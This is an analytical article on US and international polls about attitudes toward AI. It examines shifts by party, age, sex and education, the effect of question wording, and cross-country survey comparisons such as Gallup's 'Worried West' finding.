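Roser's claim holds, since about half of Republicans gave the negative answer to each of the three general questions at the top. But 51% of Republicans told Ipsos that AI is *good* for society. The 4-point lead for "good" is too small to distinguish from a tie, so Republicans may well be evenly divided. When Ipsos asked about AI's effect on people personally, 57% of Republicans called it good and 55% of Democrats called it bad. Adults overall were tied on that question, with majorities of the two parties on opposite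 sides.

Democrats and Republicans differ more in how worried they are than in whether they are worried. In Quinnipiac's poll, nearly eight in ten Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, 11 points fewer than Democrats. The gap in the share who were *very* concerned was 21 points. An opt-in poll from September gave similar results. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious.

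The parties are closer on what the government should do. In Annenberg's spring survey, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's latest poll wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders write that most people in both parties agreed that protecting workers was important.

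### How a middle answer can conceal a party gap

A middle answer can hide a gap between the parties. Suppose that in each party 50% of people are more concerned, 10% are more excited and 40% feel both equally. If everyone had to pick a side, and the negative side gained 25 of those 40 points among Democrats but only 10 among Republicans, the negative shares would be 75% and 60%, a gap of 15 points.

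This may partly explain why the parties were 7 points apart in Pew's survey and 16 points apart in Ipsos's, but it can't be the whole reason. To turn Pew's result for Republicans into Ipsos's, practically everyone in the middle would have to call AI good for society, along with a few of those who were more concerned than excited. More likely, many Republicans are uneasy about AI but still expect it to be good for the country.

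Quinnipiac's question on daily life also has no middle answer, but Democrats were 7 points more likely than Republicans to say "more harm", the same gap as in Pew's survey. Republicans were 7 points more likely to expect more good, whereas in Pew's survey hardly anyone in either party chose the positive answer. "More harm" therefore led "more good" by 27 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans.

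The results also depend on how pollsters define each party's supporters. Quinnipiac and Ipsos report independents separately, so the people they count as Democrats and Republicans are more committed to their party. Pew includes people who only slightly prefer a party, which probably narrows the gap between the two groups.

### The parties change places

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. The table shows the share of each party who told Pew they were more concerned than excited. The figures up to 2025 are based on *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), except for the Republican share for 2021, which is an estimate based on the gap of about 15 points given in Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025).

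| Survey | Democrats, % | Republicans, % | More concerned party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 31 | about 46 | Republicans, by about 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 46 | 59 | Republicans, by 13 |
| June 2025 | 51 | 50 | Level |
| June 2026 | 56 | 49 | Democrats, by 7 |

Concern rose by a similar amount in both parties between 2021 and 2023. Since then, it has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 among Republicans. These changes cancel out, so Pew's total has stayed at about half of adults since 2023.

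In the latest year, only the Democrats' 5-point rise is larger than chance would explain. Gallup reports that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, a larger drop than in any other political group, though they are still the party with the most trust.

Some of the shift may come from people changing parties rather than changing their views on AI. Pew groups people by the party they identify with at the time of each survey. If voters who were relaxed about AI began to identify with the Republicans after 2023, concern among Republicans would fall even if no one became less concerned.

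### Why Democrats became the more worried party

Roser takes his party figures from a Pew report by Monica Anderson and William Bishop, published on 16 September 2026 and titled *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs*. This reversal has several possible explanations.

The most obvious explanation is President Trump, whose administration has promoted AI by deregulating and building infrastructure. People often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they already like or dislike. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a survey of company reputations, Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them (The Washington Times, 2026).

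The timing fits reasonably well. Republicans' concern fell, and the parties drew level, sometime between the summer of 2023 and June 2025. Trump had been back in office for five months by then, so some of the change could have come before he returned. He dismissed AI warnings in September 2026, too late to affect Pew's June results.

Distrust of the government, rather than cues from their own politicians, could also have made Democrats more worried. Someone who thinks AI needs strict rules has more cause for concern when they don't trust the government writing them. Anderson and Bishop found that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats trusted the European Union (54%) than their own country. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), doubts about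 the US government's ability to regulate AI had previously been more common among Republicans, so this gap reversed too.

Another explanation is that AI threatens Democrats' jobs more than Republicans'. Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* looks at where workers in exposed jobs live and how they vote. *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) reports that the most exposed counties voted Democratic in 2024. But a county's vote doesn't show how its exposed workers feel. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 24% of employed Democrats and 26% of employed Republicans were concerned that AI could make their own jobs obsolete. If personal exposure were driving the party gap, Democrats should have been clearly more worried about their own jobs, but they are more pessimistic only about jobs in general.

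Democratic politicians have begun to campaign on anxiety about AI ahead of the next presidential election, according to Mills and Curi (2026) in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*. The article appeared on 30 October, four months after Pew's survey, so the politicians may be following their voters more than leading them. It is also unclear whether the issue favors the party. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported in September on a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on AI, but a month later Ipsos found the Democrats ahead.

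Trump's influence on opinion about AI is limited when it comes to data centres. Ipsos' *Where Republicans and Democrats stand on AI data centers* finds that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to support building them, but more Republicans oppose it than support it. Support is lower in both parties when people are asked about building in their own communities. Democrats are more likely to worry about the environment, and Republicans are more likely to want a smaller role for government.

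In February 2026, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) concluded that AI had not yet become a partisan issue, because Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on its progress and promise. Quinnipiac found the 21-point gap in strong concern the following month. Opinion is unlikely to have split that much in a few weeks, so the difference is probably due mostly to the questions asked. In May, an opt-in poll by YouGov (2026) found a 13-point gap, with 59% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society.

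### Young adults catch up, or overtake

Young adults used to be the least worried age group. The table gives McClain and Park's figures for the share of each group who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | 18–29, % | 30–49, % | 50–64, % | 65 and over, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
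| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 55 |

Concern about AI has risen by 16 points among under-30s since 2024 and fallen by 9 points among people aged 50 to 64. The share of young adults who are excited about AI dropped from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026, though it is still higher than the 4% among people over 65.

Roughly two fifths of the people in the youngest group were not in it in 2021 because they were under 18. But if the rest had not changed their minds, nearly nine in ten of these newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited to bring the group to 55%. Many young people must therefore have become more worried over those five years.

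Gallup found a larger shift in the same direction. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share who think AI does more harm than good went from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. If under-30s are about a fifth of adults, the share among older adults fell from about 42% in 2023 to 37% in 2026. Young adults therefore went from about 12 points below older adults to about 10 points above them.

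Young people were also the most negative group in the October Ipsos survey, where 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of people in their thirties and 53% of those aged 40 and over.

Quinnipiac's March poll does not show this pattern. Its youngest group, people born from 1997 to 2008, covers almost exactly the adults under 30. In that group, 78% were very or somewhat concerned, about the same as among millennials (81%), Generation X (79%) and baby boomers (82%). On harm in daily life, the youngest group and the boomers were 3 points apart. The margin of error for the youngest group is at least 7 points, so the poll could have missed a moderate age gap.

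Pew's latest results are also fairly even across ages, so the surveys' results differ less on how young people feel about AI than on how they judge what it does. In all of the surveys, young adults no longer stand out as optimistic.

Jobs are probably one reason. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years in Pew's surveys, and from 62% to 75% in one year in Gallup's. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of the youngest generation expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of boomers. Many young people are looking for their first proper job and would suffer most if employers hired fewer beginners.

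Young adults' objections to AI go beyond work. Their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, according to Gallup, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Yam and colleagues found that young adults have become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI will do for patients' health. In Quinnipiac's poll, the youngest generation opposed military use of AI to select targets by 69% to 24%, while the oldest supported it by 47% to 32%. Most young adults use chatbots, so a lack of contact with AI doesn't explain their objections. McClain and Park write that young adults are as likely to say the tools hurt their creativity as help it.

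The changes by age and by party may partly overlap, because young adults lean Democratic and older adults lean Republican. Separate results for young Republicans and older Democrats would show how much age and party each matter, but these groups would be small in most surveys.

### Women and men, graduates and others

On Quinnipiac's question about daily life, sex divides people at least as much as party does.

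| Group, March 2026 | More harm, % | More good, % | Lead of "more harm" | Very concerned about AI, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 61 | 26 | 35 | 44 |
| Men | 49 | 42 | 7 | 32 |
| No four-year degree | 58 | 31 | 27 | 38 |
| Four-year degree | 51 | 40 | 11 | 39 |

The 7-point lead among men could be due to chance, so the clear negative majority among all adults depends heavily on women. Women with jobs were also more likely than men to be concerned that AI could make their jobs obsolete (39% compared with 23%).

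Graduates expect more good from AI than other people, but they are no less worried. Eighty-six percent of graduates were at least somewhat concerned and 43% were at least somewhat excited, compared with 77% and 31% of people without a degree. Graduates are also more than twice as likely to use AI at work. The two groups disagree about health care, where graduates expected more good than harm by 50% to 39% and other adults expected more harm than good by 47% to 39%.

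### Are Americans turning against AI?

Three of the five pollsters have asked their question long enough to measure changes over a year or more. Pew's series has been flat since 2023, Gallup's fell and then rose, and Quinnipiac's rose sharply in a year and then levelled off. Part of the difference between these trends comes from when each series starts. The table shows the change in the negative answer's lead, in percentage points.

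| Pollster | 2023 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026 | 2023 to 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Gallup | −11 | +11 | 0 |
| Quinnipiac | not asked | +15 | not asked |

Quinnipiac first asked in April 2025, when Gallup's "more harm" share was at its lowest. Some of the rise in Quinnipiac's polls may therefore be a return to a level from before it began asking.

In the most recent year, Gallup's, Quinnipiac's and Pew's results all became more negative, though Pew's change could be due to chance. Many people who were already concerned may now see more harm, which would raise Gallup's and Quinnipiac's results but leave Pew's unchanged. Young adults contributed only about 2 of the 8 points by which Gallup's "more harm" share rose, so the share among older adults must have risen by about 7 points.

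Neither Quinnipiac's September poll nor Annenberg's summer wave shows a further decline in general opinion since the spring.

Americans' feelings turned sharply against AI once, between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. Their judgement of its effects improved at first, then worsened in the year to spring 2026, so the country as a whole is not turning steadily against AI. Under-30s have become steadily more negative, as have Democrats in Pew's surveys. Since 2023, the negative share among under-30s has grown by 13 points in Pew's surveys and 17 in Gallup's. Republicans and people aged 50 to 64 have become less negative on Pew's question. If that shift stops while young people and Democrats continue to grow more negative, the national negative share will start to rise again.

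## Whether other surveys agree, in the United States and abroad

Roser explains why he left out opt-in panels, but he doesn't say whether he included every survey that met his criteria. If he had missed a group of polls with more positive results, the agreement among his five would mean much less. Other American polls from 2026 give little sign that he did. CNN's poll differs most from his five, and its results are more negative than any of theirs.

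### Other American polls

NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters about AI by phone or online between 27 February and 3 March. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 26% had a favourable view of AI and 46% a negative one. Only Iran was less popular than AI among the subjects NBC asked about, which included President Trump and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Fifty-seven percent of voters said AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and 34% said the opposite.

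These leads of 20 and 23 points are close to the 21 points that Annenberg and Quinnipiac each found. The age pattern is also similar, with men and women under 35 negative by more than 40 points and men over 50 positive by 2, which is effectively a tie in a group of that size. The Washington Times doesn't explain how NBC selected the voters, so it is unclear whether the poll would have passed Roser's test.

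CNN's poll from September used a forced choice about feelings. Three quarters of Americans said the rapid growth of AI made them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY*, and News Radio 920's *Three In Four Americans Concerned About AI Growth* (2026) puts the hopeful side at 25%. The research company SSRS, which recruited Annenberg's panel, carried out the poll, so it probably used a probability sample. (Nearly nine in ten were more concerned than excited about AI surpassing human intelligence, but that question is about one alarming possibility rather than AI in general.)

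CNN's question is closer to Pew's than the forced choices about good and harm are, because it is also about feelings. Its result therefore gives a better idea of what people mean when they tell Pew they are equally concerned and excited. To get from Pew's 52% concerned and 9% excited to CNN's 75% and 25%, about 23 points would have to go to the concerned side and 16 to the excited side. This suggests that people with mixed feelings probably lean towards concern, although CNN's mention of "rapid growth" may have raised the 75%, as may the warnings from AI companies that month.

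Judgements of AI's effects seem to work the other way. Another US survey, by Ipsos, let people give a mixed answer about AI's effect on society today. Most did, while 35% said negative and 10% said positive, close to Gallup's 39% and 9%. When Ipsos made people choose a side in October, the negative share was 22 points higher and the positive share 32 points higher. This fits the idea that many people with a mixed judgement lean towards good, although the two Ipsos surveys also differed in other ways.

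The survey company Verasight asked 1,690 adults whether they agreed that AI is having a positive impact on society. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports that 59% disagreed. The remaining 41% is close to the 42% who called AI good for society in October.

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Question | Negative, % | Positive, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NBC News, February–March | 1,000 registered voters, selection method unclear | View of AI | 46 | 26 |
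| NBC News, February–March | Same voters | Whether costs or benefits are greater | 57 | 34 |
| Verasight, July | 1,690 adults, sample type unclear | Whether AI is having a positive impact on society | 59 | at most 41 |
| CNN, September | Adults, probably a probability sample | More fearful and concerned, or more hopeful and excited | 75 | 25 |

YouGov's opt-in poll in May points in the same direction, with many people in both parties pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society.

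Several pollsters have also asked about the pace of development. In January, 59% of voters told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly, 33% that the pace was right and 6% that it was too slow, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AP-NORC, which uses a randomly recruited panel, got much the same answers in October. These results are consistent with Roser's but measure something different, because someone who thinks AI will do a great deal of good can still want more time to prepare for it.

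### Polls with even or positive results

The clearest counterexample from outside the five surveys is a Fox News poll of voters from late 2025. In it, 50% called AI good in day-to-day life, so the result was either positive or a tie. The question was about AI in general, but only its effect on daily life. By April 2026, voters in a Fox News poll were more likely to say that AI hurts than that it helps in most areas. On daily life the difference was only 5 points, which could be chance in a sample of about 1,000. The two polls seem to have worded their questions differently, so they aren't good evidence that opinion worsened over the winter.

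Verasight found a near-tie on excitement, with 48% agreeing that they are excited about the possibilities AI brings to their lives. This wording favors a positive answer, because "possibilities" sounds attractive and people tend to agree with statements. The tendency to agree would also have raised the share who said they feel anxious about the rise of AI, which was 61%. The two shares add up to 109%, so at least 9% of adults were both anxious and excited.

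The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey is another exception, because more people expected AI in science and technology to improve the average person's life than to make it worse. All three exceptions concern people's own lives or science. So do the exceptions within Roser's five surveys, such as the tie when Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for people personally.

Google, which as an AI company has an obvious interest in positive results, commissioned Ipsos to survey about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries in September and October 2025. Google reports that only 33% of Americans were more excited about the possibilities of AI than concerned about its risks. That is more than three times the 10% Pew found in June 2025, presumably because Ipsos offered no middle answer or because the question paired excitement with "possibilities". It is still a minority, so the result supports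 Roser's headline.

Some polls that look like counterexamples ask about companies instead of the technology. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) measures trust in AI mainly by asking whether people trust particular AI brands "to do the right thing". The Axios Harris Poll 100 asks about company reputations. Good ratings in either would be weak evidence of how people view AI in general, because a person can think well of Google for its maps and email and still expect AI to do more harm than good.

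### The United States among 37 countries

In September 2026, Gallup published the first results of a world survey on AI, carried out with Microsoft. More adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. Gault reports that negative feelings outweighed positive ones in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. The opposite result in the United States would have been a serious problem for Roser's headline, because the question was about feelings towards AI in general.

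The wording makes this result more convincing. Gallup first tried a question much like CNN's, asking whether AI made people feel "more hopeful or more worried" about the future. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Many resisted choosing between the two. One woman in India said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A man in South Africa was proud of using ChatGPT as a 15th employee but also afraid that AI would kill us. So Gallup switched to separate yes-or-no questions about whether AI makes people feel happy, sad, worried and so on.

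Separate questions let people express worry without giving up a positive answer. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports that curiosity was by far the most common feeling worldwide. Gallup apparently counts it as positive, though people can be curious about something they dislike. Gallup also explained AI to respondents by naming familiar tools and uses, such as writing text and answering questions, while leaving out less popular uses, such as screening job applications. Both choices should have made the results more favorable to AI, but Americans were still negative on balance.

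In Gallup's world survey, 74% of Americans said they were worried about AI, and 36% thought it would mostly help the country. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, only 9% said AI does more good than harm. Gallup did both surveys in the spring and early summer of 2026, so opinion can't have changed much between them. However, the Bentley question had a middle answer and was about the present, while the world survey's question was about the future. The 36% is much closer to the positive shares in the Quinnipiac (34%) and Ipsos (42%) surveys.

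### Other countries change sides with the question

In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Across countries, the median shares were 34% more concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). About half of adults were more concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea and 19% in India. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) notes that only Italy matched the US figure.

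Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* points out that concern was more common than excitement in every country Pew surveyed except Israel and South Korea, or 23 of 25. In Gallup's survey, positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. The lists of countries differ and the surveys were a year apart, but that can't fully explain the gap. In Canada, concern was more common than excitement in Pew's survey, but positive feelings were more common than negative ones in Gallup's, even though 64% of Canadians who had heard of AI told Gallup they were worried about it.

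| Survey | Countries | What it measured | Result across countries | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, 2025 | 25 | More concerned or more excited, with a middle answer | Concern ahead in 23 | Concern ahead |
| Google and Ipsos, 2025 | 21 | More excited about possibilities or concerned about risks | 69% excited in India and in Mexico | 33% excited |
| Gallup and Microsoft, 2026 | 37 | Several positive and negative feelings, yes or no | Positive feelings ahead in 34 | Negative feelings ahead |

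In much of the world, then, a pollster can get a positive or a negative result by changing the question. "No matter how you ask" holds for the United States in these three surveys, but it would be false for Canada.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a yearly survey covering 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness about AI were nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often felt both. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that 59% of people worldwide see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while 52% say it makes them nervous. The American polls show the same difference between judgements and feelings.

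### The "Paradox of the Worried West"

Gallup found that people who use AI more often generally trust it more and feel better about it, and that countries with more users tend to be more positive. Some rich Western countries are exceptions, with many daily users and a great deal of worry. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who reported the results in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026), told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all rank near the top for worry.

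Gault makes the paradox hard to follow by writing that a median of 43% of people used AI daily. That figure is almost certainly the share who had ever used AI, because ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, says that 57% of people on average had never used it. It can't be the share of daily users, because Singapore had the largest such share in the survey, and Begeek puts it at 46%. Daily use is much rarer in most countries, and Canada's 29% is high.

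AI users can be less worried than non-users even if a country with many users is more worried than a country with few. Suppose that in one country 40% of people use AI daily, and 60% of these users and 75% of everyone else are worried. In another, 10% use it daily, and 30% of these users and 45% of everyone else are worried. Users are less worried in both countries, but 69% of all people are worried in the first and about 44% in the second. The difference in use doesn't explain why worry is so high among both users and non-users in the first country. The United States resembles that country, since 68% of its daily users were worried, only 6 points fewer than all Americans.

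Jobs are one possible reason. *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) describes a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, which found a gap between advanced and emerging economies that fears for white-collar jobs might explain. Chatbots can do parts of office work, which is more common in rich countries. But Singapore is rich and has many office jobs, and 77% of people there who know about AI think it will help the country. People outside the West also expect job losses, according to *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), which reports on a separate Pew survey that also covered 37 countries. That survey found concern about AI especially widespread in high-income countries, so wealth seems to matter, even if it doesn't fully explain the differences between countries.

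People in poorer countries may also have more to gain from AI. A chatbot that gives decent medical advice is more useful to someone who lives far from a doctor than to someone with a good clinic nearby. None of these surveys tests this directly, and Singapore doesn't fit this explanation well either.

Diego-Rosell suggests that a country's general mood may affect how its people react to AI, since people who are already stressed or worried may also feel worse about a new technology. This would partly explain why countries as different as the United States, Egypt and Palestine are grouped together, though Americans and Palestinians have very different reasons for anxiety. It would also fit many Americans' pessimism about the direction of their country. Gallup can't tell how much of the worry is about AI itself.

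Trust in government may also matter. *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows* (Jungco, 2025) reports that across Pew's 25 countries in 2025, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI. Averaging Republicans and Democrats gives about 45% for the United States. People who don't expect anyone to control the risks have more reason to worry about them. But the 10-point gap is fairly small, and worry about AI could itself lower people's trust in governments to handle it.

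Gault points to the warnings Americans have heard from AI companies and their employees. Those warnings can't explain much of the difference in Gallup's survey, because Gallup finished its interviews in July, before the most prominent calls for a slowdown. And Americans were already among the most concerned people in the world when Pew asked in early 2025.

The name "Worried West" may also be too simple. Diego-Rosell called the worry "a uniquely Western phenomenon", but he had not yet seen results for France or Germany, and two of the three countries with more negative than positive feelings are in the Middle East. In Pew's survey, Brazil was as concerned as Australia. The evidence better supports a broader divide between rich and poor countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* covers 47 countries and finds that 39% of people in advanced economies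 trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones.

### The limits of comparing countries

Gallup asked only people who had heard of AI how they felt about it. This group includes nearly everyone in the United States but leaves out a large part of the population in some other countries. If 60% of adults in a country have heard of AI and 70% of those feel positive about it, Gallup's figure will be 70%, although only 42% of all adults have said they feel positive. People who have heard of AI are also likely to be younger and better educated than the rest, and perhaps keener on technology. Asking only them may therefore account for some of the optimism in poorer countries, but it can't explain the optimism in Singapore.

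Online surveys have a similar problem. Ipsos (2026) reports that it ran its survey for Google online in all 21 countries, including India and Brazil. Where many villagers rarely go online, such a sample consists largely of connected people in cities, who probably use AI more and like it better. Ipsos's yearly survey has the same weakness in some countries. Ipsos's finding that 69% of Indians were more excited than concerned is best read as applying to connected Indians.

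Translation matters most for questions about feelings. A translator might render "excited" with a word that suggests joy, agitation or mild interest, and fewer people will probably choose a stronger word. "Concerned" can also end up closer to "interested" or "afraid". Such choices alone could produce a difference of 5 or 10 points between two countries. But 16% of South Koreans and 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited, and that gap is probably too large to come from translation alone.

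Pew's US figures also come from its American panel, whose members mostly answer on the web, while people in most of the other countries spoke to an interviewer. Some people may be more polite about a new technology when talking to an interviewer. In China, where the government promotes AI, people may also be reluctant to criticise it, so the 90% with positive feelings in Gallup's survey deserves some caution.

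These problems affect the ranking of countries much more than the direction of opinion within the United States. When Gallup compares Americans' positive feelings with their negative ones, it compares answers from the same people in the same language.
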